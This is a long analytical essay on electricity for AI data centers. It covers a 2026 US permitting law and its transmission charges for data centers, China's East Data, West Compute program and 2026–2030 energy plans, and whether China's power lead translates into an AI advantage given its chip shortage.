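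The extra $35 billion would come to about $270 per household if all of it went to the roughly 130 million American households. They would get less in practice, because businesses pay transmission charges too. The cost is unlikely to deter many AI companies, because it would be spread across the whole industry, and investors plan to spend more than $100 billion on the Paducah campus alone.

ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) reports two different descriptions of this duty by politicians. After the House vote, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that the developer of a data center has "got to develop power to supply it", which sounds like a duty to build power plants. Whitehouse spoke of paying for upgrades to the grid. Orrick and Goggin and colleagues also describe a federal rule about the cost of transmission.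 States can choose to add further protections from a list in the law called the "Ratepayer Protection Floor".

The administration also has a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to cover the cost of powering their data centers. A binding transmission charge is easier to enforce than a promise, but regulators still have to work out what each data center owes. The cost of a new substation beside a data center is easy to trace. It's harder to say who should pay for a line that serves a whole region, as Paullin (2026) explained in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, a report on a deal between Google and an Indiana utility.

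State and federal officials were already arguing about this before BAAJA passed. In July 2026, a lawyer for Virginia's utility regulator said that other customers were subsidizing large new users in a "glaring" way, whichever method the regulator chose for dividing the costs (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*). In August, the regulator ordered the utility Dominion to charge some transmission costs directly to data centers, but left open whether the same rule should cover lines farther from the site (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*).

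Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order on connecting large users failed to address who would pay for upgrades to the PJM grid (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Utilities also risk building for data centers that never open. In October, the Energy Department told FERC that tracking delayed and canceled projects could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

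BAAJA also creates a Data Center Community Assistance Program to give local governments technical advice, which a county with a small planning office may need to judge a developer's claims about noise, water or power. But the law's largest benefit to data centers is indirect. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called it "very much a data center bill" because power is the main obstacle to new AI infrastructure. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both the opponents' claim that the bill is a pure gift to the industry and some supporters' claim that it won't help data centers at all. The evidence supports Heatmap's view, because data centers will pay more for the grid but should get power sooner.

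### How the bill passed

Congress had been trying to pass a law like this for years. In 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and John Barrasso proposed one that would have expanded federal authority over transmission. According to the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, their compromise failed because of "unresolved political demands", including one about liquefied natural gas exports.

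In December 2025 the House passed two narrower bills. The SPEED Act covered NEPA reviews and the lawsuits over them. The PERMIT Act covered the Clean Water Act, including state certifications. It passed 221 to 205, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *House Approves Sweeping Clean Water Act Reforms*. Only 11 Democrats voted for the SPEED Act and six for the PERMIT Act. Republicans did not have the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, so a permitting law had to offer Democrats more than these bills did.

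Two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and two Democrats, Heinrich and Whitehouse, introduced BAAJA on September 30, 2026. The bill limited NEPA lawsuits, strengthened transmission rules, protected issued permits and raised charges for data centers.

Democrats won control of the House in the November midterms, and some wanted to wait for the new Congress and write a bill that did more for solar and wind. Oregon's senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, held up the final vote to demand amendments, including a ban on data centers on public land. Republicans blocked Merkley's effort to guarantee votes on the amendments, and the bill passed without any from rank-and-file senators.

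The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19. Fifteen Democrats supported it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, while Republicans Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds opposed it, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The Senate had put its text into H.R. 2347, a tax bill the House had already passed, so the law has a House number. The House accepted the Senate's version on December 1 by 249 to 176. Most House Democrats voted no, but 46 voted yes. Trump signed it two days later.

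### Why renewable-energy companies and environmental groups disagreed

Clean-energy trade groups supported the bill, while most environmental organizations opposed it. Solar and wind companies had good reason to support it. Their projects need long transmission lines because the sunniest and windiest land is often far from cities, and opponents often sue over the projects. The Trump administration had also shown that it would block wind farms, which made protection for permits especially valuable.

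Environmental groups lose some of their power to stop gas pipelines and other projects in court. Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project said the bill would lead to more pipelines and more gas plants for data centers, and that the resulting pollution would outweigh the benefits for renewable energy. Abigail Dillen of Earthjustice Action called the bill an affront to the sovereignty of Native American tribes.

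Much of this disagreement is about what companies will build once permits are easier to get. Many large data-center companies prefer gas plants, but the long wait for gas turbines gives developers who need power soon a strong reason to build solar farms and batteries instead. This makes the renewable companies' optimism reasonable for the next few years, but less so for the 2030s, when more turbines and pipelines could be available.

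The case for waiting was weaker. A Democratic House could have written a greener bill in 2027, but the bill would have needed Trump's signature or a veto override by Congress.

### Bills, jobs and foreign rivals

Supporters made three separate arguments for faster permits.

Trump and the bill's sponsors promised lower energy bills. More power plants and lines should hold down prices if demand stays the same, but the law also helps data centers connect to the grid, which adds demand. Customers will see lower bills only if supply grows faster than demand or if the new charges on data centers cover the costs those centers create. Supporters also promised jobs, and business lobbies and unions welcomed the bill. The construction jobs should be real, but electricians are scarce, so workers may move between projects without total employment rising.

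The argument about rival countries extended beyond AI. During the House debate on the SPEED Act, Representative Tim Walberg said that permitting delays made the United States more dependent on foreign countries, including its adversaries, according to the Congressional Record. *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress*, a paper from the office of Rep. Scott Peters, warned about American "economic competitiveness". Neither argument depends on which side builds a particular AI model first.

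The law fits the growth view well. It makes many kinds of construction easier, sets no deadline for the country to have a certain amount of power, and gives no preference to companies that train frontier models. This fit doesn't show that Congress acted on a theory about AI, since legislators had wanted permitting reform long before data centers became a large issue, and they named this bill after affordability and jobs.

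Forecasts of the law's effects deserve caution. Jarrod Agen, who directs the White House's National Energy Dominance Council, told reporters that the law would unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment and raise wages and savings. Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives, had already used the same figure for permitting reform in general in *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Would Help America Build Faster*. The group counted more than 650 major projects waiting for federal permits, or about $2.3 billion per project if the two figures describe the same projects. It also forecast $1.7 trillion to $2.4 trillion in economic growth and enough power for 38 million to 54 million homes.

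These figures are better treated as an upper limit for BAAJA than as a prediction, because some of the waiting projects would have won approval under the old rules, and others will get permits but still lack a turbine, a grid connection or a customer. The $35 billion that Goggin and colleagues expect from data centers is a more useful estimate of savings for other customers because it concerns a specific change in the law.

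### Local opposition to data centers

Heatmap's polling found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. The question is about nearby construction, so the result doesn't show that 71% want fewer data centers in the country. But companies have to build every data center near somebody, and Heatmap has followed disputes in hundreds of towns. Anger about data centers and electricity prices also helped Democrats win the midterms.

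Opponents of BAAJA tried to use this anger. According to Heatmap, a leaked transcript shows that within hours of the bill's release they planned to criticize it by tying it to data centers. Its supporters responded by emphasizing the new charges. Public anger may therefore have made Congress tougher on data centers without stopping it from speeding up the power projects that data centers need.

Local governments can resist more directly. A county can refuse to rezone farmland or adopt a moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects like those around Oak Ridge. A two-year ban is a serious setback for a company that wants to train a model in 2028, but it matters much less to a national program that will last decades.

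BAAJA gives Washington more power over some refusals than others.

| Who refuses | What | Effect of BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| A state utility regulator | An interstate transmission line | FERC can approve more lines over the state's objection |
| A state environmental agency | Water-quality certification | The state needs stronger evidence to refuse |
| A state or county | Land use for a data center | Advice for local governments, but no general federal override |

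States had used water-quality certification to stop major projects. New York, for example, denied it to the Constitution gas pipeline in 2016, and the developers later abandoned the project. A state can still refuse certification under BAAJA, but its decision will be harder to defend.

FERC's new authority over transmission lines may be hard to use. Its commissioners would have to overrule a state government, probably after years of local protest, and they have almost no experience of doing so. The threat of being overruled could still help, since a state that expects to lose may prefer to negotiate a better route or more money for landowners.

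Faster federal permits do little for data centers themselves when a county refuses to approve them. A developer can look for a friendlier county or lease federal land. Merkley's proposed ban would have prevented those leases, and Democrats could try again in the new Congress.

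## China's plan to build power and computing together

Most of China's people live in the east, while its best wind, strongest sunshine and largest stretches of empty land are in the north and west. In early 2022 the government launched *East Data, West Compute*, a program to place data centers where energy is plentiful and connect them to users in the east. In June 2026 it published a five-year energy plan that goes further by having officials choose sites for power plants and data centers together.

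### Moving data instead of electricity

East Data, West Compute steers data centers into eight regional hubs. Four are near many customers: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area, and Chengdu–Chongqing in the southwest. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, have plenty of power but much less local demand for computing.

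Cheap energy is the main reason for moving data centers west. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America’s hidden arms race with China*, adds that the western provinces are cooler, so data centers there need less cooling. Engineers measure a data center's efficiency by dividing its total electricity use by the amount that reaches its computers. *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 government action plan for greener data centers, set a target of bringing China's average below 1.5 by the end of 2025. Computers that draw 100 megawatts need 150 megawatts in total at a ratio of 1.5, but 120 at a ratio of 1.2, which is easier to reach in a cold climate.

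China also brings a good deal of western power to data centers in the east. The country runs 25 ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines, which lose little power over long distances, according to *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (李, 2026), a China Youth Daily article. But each new line needs towers across several provinces, while a fiber-optic cable is cheap and can follow an existing road or railway.

Distance delays the data slightly. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip between Shanghai and a data center 1,500 kilometers away takes at least 15 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice. Driverless cars, assembly-line machines and online games might need a faster response. Model training, backups, video rendering and overnight data analysis can be done at almost any distance from users. The 2024 action plan supports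 moving this kind of "non-real-time" computing to the western hubs.

Data volume can be a bigger obstacle than the delay. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes more than nine days over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and about 22 hours over a link 10 times as fast. So the hubs need high-capacity fiber between them, and software that can send a customer's job to whichever hub has spare machines. The government calls the intended result an integrated national computing network.

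Officials also restricted where companies could build. Under the action plan, new large data centers should go to the hubs first, and the hubs were to receive more than 60% of all new computing capacity by the end of 2025. The government would in principle allow no new large data centers in cities where companies had filled less than half the racks in data centers open for at least a year.

Computing has shifted toward energy-rich regions. Electricity use by computing at the Inner Mongolia hub grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years, compared with 33.3% at Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, according to the People's Daily article *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (王, 2026). At those rates, use more than quadruples in three years in Inner Mongolia and slightly more than doubles around Beijing. The east is still growing quickly, so the program has mostly redirected new construction rather than emptied eastern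 data centers.

### From 170 to 800 terawatt-hours

China's computing centers used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity. Wang Hongzhi, director of the National Energy Administration, said at a meeting in Shenzhen in May 2026 that the agency expects them to use 800 TWh in 2030, or about 6% (廖, 2026, *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*). The figures cover ordinary data centers as well as those for AI.

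The forecast implies that use will grow 4.7-fold in five years, from 170 to 800, or about 36% a year.

| Year | Use at 36% annual growth | Added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 170 TWh | |
| 2026 | 232 TWh | 62 TWh |
| 2027 | 316 TWh | 84 TWh |
| 2028 | 431 TWh | 115 TWh |
| 2029 | 587 TWh | 156 TWh |
| 2030 | 800 TWh | 213 TWh |

The agency describes the increase as "over 100 TWh" a year, though the average would have to be 126 TWh. With steady percentage growth, more than half of the total increase would come in 2029 and 2030, so planners will not know for several years whether they have built too much.

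Other forecasters expect much less. In May 2025, the People's Daily (人民日报, 2025) cited a forecast of just over 400 TWh for 2030. The Beijing Institute of Technology expects 526 TWh, or 4.8% of national use, according to China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026). Starting from 170 TWh, these forecasts imply growth of 19% and 25% a year. The institute's figures imply total national use of about 10,950 TWh in 2030, only slightly more than in 2025, which is hard to believe given how many power plants China is adding.

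The official forecast is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's. The IEA put the world's data-center electricity use at about 415 TWh in 2024 and expects it to nearly double between 2025 and 2030, an increase of a little under 500 TWh. The Chinese agency expects an increase of 630 TWh in China alone. It may count more kinds of facilities than the IEA does, or expect far more AI.

Early figures for 2026 are mixed. The 307 data centers in Guangdong, on the south coast, used 18.5% more electricity from January through April than a year earlier, according to 陈 (2026), in *算力用电创新高 多地加码新能源,绿电直连新政开启消纳新模式*. That is about half the growth rate needed to meet the national forecast, although the government wants new computing capacity to be built elsewhere. But China's AI computing capacity grew 146% in the year to September 2026, according to 李's article. Electricity use should grow more slowly than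 capacity because newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour, and some of the new chips may be idle.

If the official forecast is right, China's computing will draw an average of 91 GW in 2030, less than the 100 GW that Aschenbrenner imagined for a single American cluster that year.

### The energy plan for 2026–2030

The June 2026 energy plan is the first in China to include computing's demand for power. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, thinks this is as significant as the first mention of "new energy" in an earlier plan, according to Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan*. The government's 2025 policy on AI and energy was about using AI in power plants, mines and oil fields. It did not address how to supply AI with electricity, according to a note with the translation in CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development*.

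The targets below come from the energy plan, *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划* (2026), and a more detailed power-system plan that followed in August, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*.

| Measure | 2025 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| Total generating capacity | 3,890 GW | 5,400 GW |
| Share of capacity that burns no fossil fuel | 61.7% | 65% |
| Share of electricity made without fossil fuel | 42.3% | 50% |
| Capacity to send power from west to east | 340 GW | Over 420 GW |
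| Batteries and other new types of storage | 136 GW | 300 GW |

Under the plan, China would add about 1,510 GW of generating capacity in five years. Yew and Wen (2026) put the renewable share of this growth at two-thirds in *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race*. The plan's percentages imply a slightly higher share of nearly three-quarters, or about 1,110 GW, partly because they include nuclear power. They also allow for about 400 GW of additional coal and gas capacity.

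Fossil-fuel plants could therefore produce more electricity in 2030 than they do now, even with a smaller share of the total. Analysts at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimated that the 50% target allows about 10.6% more fossil generation, according to Dialogue Earth. The plan calls for national coal consumption to peak by 2030 but sets no limit on coal-fired generation.

The Energy Administration's percentages imply that national electricity use will rise by about 2,700 TWh, from 10,600 TWh to 13,300 TWh. That increase is only about a fifth of what the 1,510 GW of new plants could produce at full output, because many will be solar and wind farms and the planners want many coal plants to run less often and serve as a reserve.

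Computing would take 630 TWh of the increase, or a little under a quarter. The rest would supply other uses in a growing economy, including charging for more than 110 million electric vehicles. The government wants electricity to provide 35% of the energy that consumers and businesses use, up from 30%, so China would need many new power plants even without AI.

Total investment in China's major energy projects and new kinds of energy business should exceed 20 trillion yuan (about $3 trillion) by 2030, including more than 5 trillion for the grid, according to China Policy's *blueprint for new energy system with over C¥20 tn in investment* (2026). The largest grid company, State Grid, plans to spend up to 4 trillion yuan, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). Grid companies invested just over 600 billion yuan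 in the first nine months of 2026, or about 800 billion a year, so they will have to invest faster to reach 5 trillion by 2030.

Officials described the plan as a shift in emphasis from adding wind and solar farms to building a system that can use their output (郑, 2026, *China's new energy roadmap shifts focus from capacity expansion to system building*). China Policy quotes a State Grid researcher who expects yearly investment in storage and other balancing equipment to average nearly eight times its 2022 level. Data centers need this balancing more than most customers because they run all night and a very small voltage disturbance can damage equipment or corrupt data.

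### Computing follows power

Chinese planners use the slogan "compute follows power" for putting data centers where energy is available. Under the energy plan, officials are to coordinate large renewable bases with the national computing hubs. The power-system plan directs them to plan individual power and computing projects together.

The closest form of coordination is a direct connection, in which a wind or solar farm supplies a data center over a dedicated line. China's first project of this kind for a data center opened in July 2025 in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. It has 300 megawatts of wind and solar power and 45 megawatts of storage, and should supply more than 0.8 terawatt-hours a year, enough to run a data center with a constant load of about 91 megawatts. But the storage could cover only half of that load on a calm night, so the data center would still need another source of power.

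Direct connections are still rare. By the end of September 2026, provincial and local governments had approved 12 for computing. If each supplied as much as the first one in Ulanqab, they would provide less than 10 TWh a year, under 2% of the increase expected by 2030. Rules issued in May allow several users to share a direct connection and give computing priority, which should make the projects easier to finance. Even so, most new data centers will depend on the public grid.

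New data centers at the national hubs must also get more than 80% of their power from green sources. They can meet this target by buying green power on the market or by connecting directly to a source, so it is probably easier to meet than the hour-by-hour test in Biden's order. Some new data centers in Inner Mongolia and Gansu have already passed 80%.

Some local governments have used electricity prices to promote Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that authorities in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used domestic AI chips. Data centers using foreign chips, such as Nvidia's, did not qualify. If a Chinese chip needs 40% more electricity than a foreign one for the same work, halving the price of electricity still makes its power bill 30% lower. The discount therefore helps the domestic chip industry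 grow, but it also encourages companies to use chips that consume more of the electricity the government is working to supply.

### Waiting for the grid in northern Hebei

Despite central planning, data centers in China can wait years for a grid connection, as they do in the United States. In northern Hebei, the area around Beijing that includes part of a national hub, data centers already use more than 10% of the electricity. Local governments there can attract a project and get construction started fairly quickly, but connecting it to the grid takes longer. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Wang Zesen, a researcher at State Grid's northern Hebei subsidiary, as saying that connection to a high-voltage substation, at 220 kilovolts or above, takes three to five years "even in the fastest case".

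A developer who can finish a data center in two years might therefore wait another one to three for power. Demand will also have changed by then, since computing's electricity use would triple in four years at the growth rate of the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei hub.

China has had many data centers with power but few customers. Webster mentioned reports in 2025 that many of its AI data centers were unused. The 2024 action plan set a target of only 60% rack use nationwide by the end of 2025, which suggests that officials already considered empty racks a serious problem. This is a predictable risk of moving computing away from its customers, since cheap land and power in a western city do not guarantee that a bank in Shanghai will move its work there.

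Cities may also have agreed to build more than is realistic. By October 2026 Ulanqab had signed agreements for 109 computing centers with more than 7 million racks. Even at 2.5 kilowatts a rack, a low figure for AI, the racks would need about 17.5 GW. That is nearly a fifth of the average load the Energy Administration expects from all of China's computing in 2030. One city in Inner Mongolia is unlikely to get that much, so developers will probably never build many of these centers.

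AI also puts an unusual strain on the grid. A traditional rack uses several kilowatts, but AI racks are moving toward a megawatt. The load from chips answering users' questions can rise or fall within milliseconds, much faster than a power plant can respond. The problem is worse if a cloud passes over a solar farm at the same moment. Grid operators have trouble preparing for these swings because they can see how much electricity a data center draws but not what its computers are about to do. The companies, grid operators and regulators haven't yet agreed on how to share that information.

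### Eleven data centers and an evening peak

In August 2026, electricity demand in northern Hebei broke several records. During one evening peak, State Grid told computing centers in the area that supply was tight and invited them to help. Eleven volunteered and freed more than 100 megawatts within about 10 minutes, the first coordinated adjustment of that size in China.

Data centers can help at such times because much of their work is not urgent. An operator can pause a training run, or postpone an analysis that a customer does not need until morning, and finish the work when power is cheaper. Electricity prices in Shandong and Sichuan sometimes fall below zero on sunny or windy afternoons, so an operator can also save money by moving night work to the daytime.

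The trial was small by national standards. The power-system plan calls for the ability to cut peak demand by more than 100 GW by 2030, a thousand times as much as in the trial. Ten minutes is also far too slow to handle millisecond swings in load, which require batteries or other fast equipment. A smaller transaction followed in September, when two data centers in Wuhan offered 15 MW of flexible demand through a *virtual power plant*, a system that manages many small sources and users of power as one plant.

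Flexible data centers might do more good by shortening the wait for a grid connection. Grid companies have to build for the busiest hours of the year. If a new data center could reliably cut its use in those hours, existing lines might have room for it the rest of the time. But State Grid would have to trust the data center to respond every time, and one voluntary trial is not enough evidence that it would. A data center that mostly serves users in real time would have much less work to postpone.

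Wang Zesen argues that the United States is pursuing "supply expansion", while China is making better use of existing resources by scheduling computing jobs, connecting data centers directly to green power and placing them near energy sources. Liao Yu, of the China-Germany Innovation Alliance, says that Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have 200 to 300 people working on energy, while Chinese companies usually leave the problem to the grid. Liao suggests that the grid serves these companies so well that their own energy skills have weakened.

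This is partly true, but China is also expanding supply by adding 1,500 GW, and Trump's AI Action Plan also begins with getting more from existing plants and lines. The main difference is that state agencies and state-owned grid companies coordinate much of the process in China, while technology companies in the United States often arrange their own power. China's approach should help when a data center needs new transmission across several provinces, although the delays in northern Hebei show that this advantage can be limited.

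### What Chinese leaders want

The reasons officials give in the energy plan are mostly about energy. They want secure supplies, lower emissions and control over important technologies, so that China holds its "energy rice bowl" firmly in its own hands. They present computing as one of several industries, along with advanced manufacturing and hydrogen, that could use western electricity near where it is produced. According to a summary by the World Internet Conference (2026), an action plan that four agencies issued in April 2026 similarly aims to provide reliable and cleaner power for computing and to expand the use of AI in the energy industry.

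The power-system plan adds the principle of "power first", which 王 (2026) explains in a China Energy News commentary as building electricity supply somewhat ahead of demand to support economic growth and new industries. The government requires the ratio of available power to demand to exceed 1.1 by 2030, but the 5,400 GW of total capacity is only an expectation. The government would have little reason to require spare capacity across the whole country if it wanted electricity for one enormous training run.

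International rivalry is also part of the reasoning. Zhang Lin of the China Electricity Council, an industry association, told the China Youth Daily that coordinating power and computing was the way for China to win a global competitive advantage in the computing industry. This claim is about commercial strength and fits the growth view well. The Washington Examiner article goes further, presenting East Data, West Compute as a cornerstone of Xi Jinping's ambition to dominate AI.

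Neither of the two 2026 power plans mentions AGI or superintelligence. That is weak evidence about Chinese leaders' aims, because energy officials would not normally announce the country's goals for advanced AI. The timing and layout of the construction are better evidence. The government began East Data, West Compute in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT started the current competition over language models. By the end of 2025, China had 42 AI clusters of at least 10,000 chips each. Some are probably much larger, but the program still spreads computing across many cities and makes it available to ordinary customers.

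Webster concludes from China's public actions that it is making a long-term effort to adopt AI. China's AI Plus policy, which aims to spread AI through the economy, supports this reading. Webster also argues that the Communist Party considers AGI a possible threat to political stability, so Chinese technologists have reason to keep quiet about it even if they expect it soon. DeepSeek is the main exception. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude similarly, but more cautiously, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

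Beijing may also be doing both. Webster reports a warning from the China scholar Julian Gewirtz that the government may be secretly committed to reaching AGI before the United States. If officials believed that AGI was dangerous in private hands, the state would have a reason to develop it quietly, and outsiders could infer very little from the lack of public enthusiasm. Webster also raises the possibility that China is considering a huge AGI data center in the "Beijing Military City", a large military complex.

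Foreign governments could not use national electricity figures to rule out such a project. A 1 GW training site running all year would use only about 5% of the electricity China's computing centers used in 2025, and a 5 GW site would use a similar share of the 2030 forecast. Governments would have a better chance of finding the site by looking for the substations, cooling equipment and power lines around it.

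The public evidence on this construction fits the growth view much better than the breakthrough view. Most of the new electricity is for purposes other than AI, the siting rules favor cheap energy over secrecy, and officials are willing to stop new data centers where existing ones are half empty. China could still race later. The grid and power plants would be just as useful for one very large training site. But the government would first have to gather enough chips there, and they are now spread across dozens of clusters.

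## Does more electricity give China the lead in AI?

China generated about 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to Yew and Wen. OpenAI calls China's lead in building electricity supply the *electron gap* and warns that the United States could lose its lead in AI because of it. The company is right that American data centers wait too long for power. But extra electricity helps China's AI companies only if they have chips to use it, and they have far fewer than their American rivals.

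### OpenAI's case for closing the gap

The phrase appears in OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). A month later, Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, used it in a submission to the White House's science office. He wrote that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. China's additions that year equaled about a third of all American capacity, which OpenAI put at 1,251 GW.

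Lehane argued that the American advantage in AI rests on electricity. He said China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and treats generating capacity as the basis of industrial strength. OpenAI also found in an internal analysis that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to American economic growth over three years.

Lehane asked the U.S. government to set a target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, about twice what the United States built in 2024. To help reach it, he proposed that Congress extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and to makers of servers and transformers. He also asked the government to stockpile copper and other materials, help finance transmission lines and speed up environmental reviews.

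OpenAI would benefit from most of this, since it plans to build 10 GW of data centers for $500 billion under its Stargate project. But people with other interests make similar claims. In *GT Economic Investigates*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Li (2026) compares the AI contest to a barrel that holds only as much as its shortest stave allows, and thinks power is what limits the United States.

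### How much electricity AI needs

Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Running 50 GW all year takes 438 TWh, about a tenth of the electricity the United States generates and 4% of what China generates.

The table combines figures from Lehane, Li, and Yew and Wen with two newer estimates. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted data-center capacity for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs and production records to estimate where AI chips ended up.

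| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | About 4,400 TWh | 10,600 TWh |
| Generating capacity added, 2024 | 51 GW | 429 GW |
| Electricity used by data centers | 192 TWh (2024) | 170 TWh (2025) |
| Forecast for data centers, 2030 | 649 TWh (11.8% of national use) | 800 TWh (about 6%) |
| Data-center capacity, 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW |
| Share of AI computing power installed since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

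Data centers in China and the United States recently used similar amounts of electricity, yet the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power. Many data centers in both countries do ordinary computing, and Chinese AI chips do less work per kilowatt-hour. The Chinese electricity figure may also cover more kinds of facilities. It implies an average draw of 19 GW, or about 80% of the capacity that Everlyn and colleagues counted. Such high use is hard to reconcile with the reports of empty racks, which Everlyn and colleagues also doubt.

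Comparing new capacity in gigawatts exaggerates China's advantage. Chinese planners expect national electricity use to rise by only about 1.8 TWh for each gigawatt they add by 2030, partly because many of the new plants are solar and wind farms. At that rate, the 429 GW added in 2024 would supply about 770 TWh a year, as much as 88 GW of plants running nonstop. That is still more than twice what the two countries' data centers use combined.

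OpenAI's target of 100 GW a year is also much larger than data centers alone would need. The American forecast in the table implies that their electricity use will grow by an average of 76 TWh a year, which 9 GW of plants running nonstop could supply. Lehane wanted the rest to cover other demand and replace retiring plants. A yearly target for the whole economy fits the growth view much better than the breakthrough view, although Lehane also promised that it would "fuel American AI dominance".

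### Why national totals mislead

A country can have plenty of electricity and still be unable to deliver it to a particular data center. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, gives the example of West London, where a cluster of data centers used up much of the local grid's capacity. From 2022, some housing developers there heard that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

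The pressure in the United States is similarly uneven. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare the data-center demand they expect in 2030 with each region's generation. Projected demand is over 25% of generation in Oregon and 20–30% in Virginia, but below 10% in Texas. They consider 25% the point at which a region may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak times. Their estimates are rough because they cover six companies and rely on language models to extract building plans from documents.

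Peak demand matters as much as location, and an annual total in terawatt-hours does not show it. Suppose a region uses 53 GW on average but 100 GW on the hottest afternoon of the year, and has just enough power plants for that afternoon. It could run another 20 GW of data centers on most nights without building more plants, but it could not run any of them on the hottest afternoon.

China has more spare generating capacity than the United States. Goldman Sachs predicts that China will have about 400 GW to spare by 2030, roughly three times what all the world's data centers will then need, according to *China Is Winning the Electricity Race So Far*, in which NAM, an American manufacturers' lobby, summarizes a Wall Street Journal article. PJM, the largest American grid operator, has fallen short of its target for reserves (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). But China's spare power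 still has to reach the data centers, and grid connections in northern Hebei take three to five years.

### Chips without power, and power without chips

China's AI chips use very little of its electricity. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would draw about 30 GW. China owns about 11% of AI computing, measured by power draw, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects each region's share of AI computing. That share would draw about 3.3 GW, or 29 TWh a year, which is less than 0.3% of the electricity China generates. Ten times as many chips would still need less than 3%.

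The best argument for China's advantage is that cheap, plentiful power lets companies use less efficient chips. A data center with weaker chips can match one with better chips by running more of them, if it can get enough. Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, cannot make nearly enough chips for this. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

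Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test because it is in one of China's most energy-rich regions. It is among the country's largest by AI computing capacity. Using satellite images and public documents, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

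Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts to run its computers. By early 2028 it should have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s and 351 megawatts. Its electrical capacity would double while its computing power rose by only 74%. The record for the largest AI data center has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would more than quadruple over the same period.

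China's AI computing capacity grew 146% in the year to September 2026, or about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI found that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown at the same rate since 2024, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. If both rates continued, China would roughly keep its share of the world's AI computing capacity. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will reach about 15% by 2031, which would probably require more memory or imported chips than Epoch AI's more pessimistic forecast for Huawei allows.

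An older estimate, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, gave China a slightly larger share, with 15% of the performance of the world's large AI clusters to the United States' roughly three-quarters. Because the methods differ, the two estimates are poor evidence that China's share has fallen, but both show a large American lead.

### How a data center connects to the American grid

To build a 500-megawatt data center in a region with a grid operator such as PJM, a company first applies to the local utility or grid operator, stating where the site is, how much power it needs and when. Some developers request power they may never use or submit similar requests in several places, so planners have trouble telling how many projects are real.

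Engineers then add the data center to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload when demand is high, including after another piece of equipment fails. This study takes about nine months in some regions, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case.

If the study finds a problem, the utility plans upgrades, such as putting better wires on an existing line, installing devices that steer power away from crowded lines, or building a substation. A new long-distance line would add years. The utility must also order transformers, which typically take two to three years to arrive. Yew and Wen report that waits for critical grid equipment have doubled in three years, and the United States buys many of its transformers abroad, including from China.

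Other customers may have to pay for the upgrades if the company cancels the data center or opens it late. To prevent this, a regulator can require the company to guarantee a minimum payment before the work starts.

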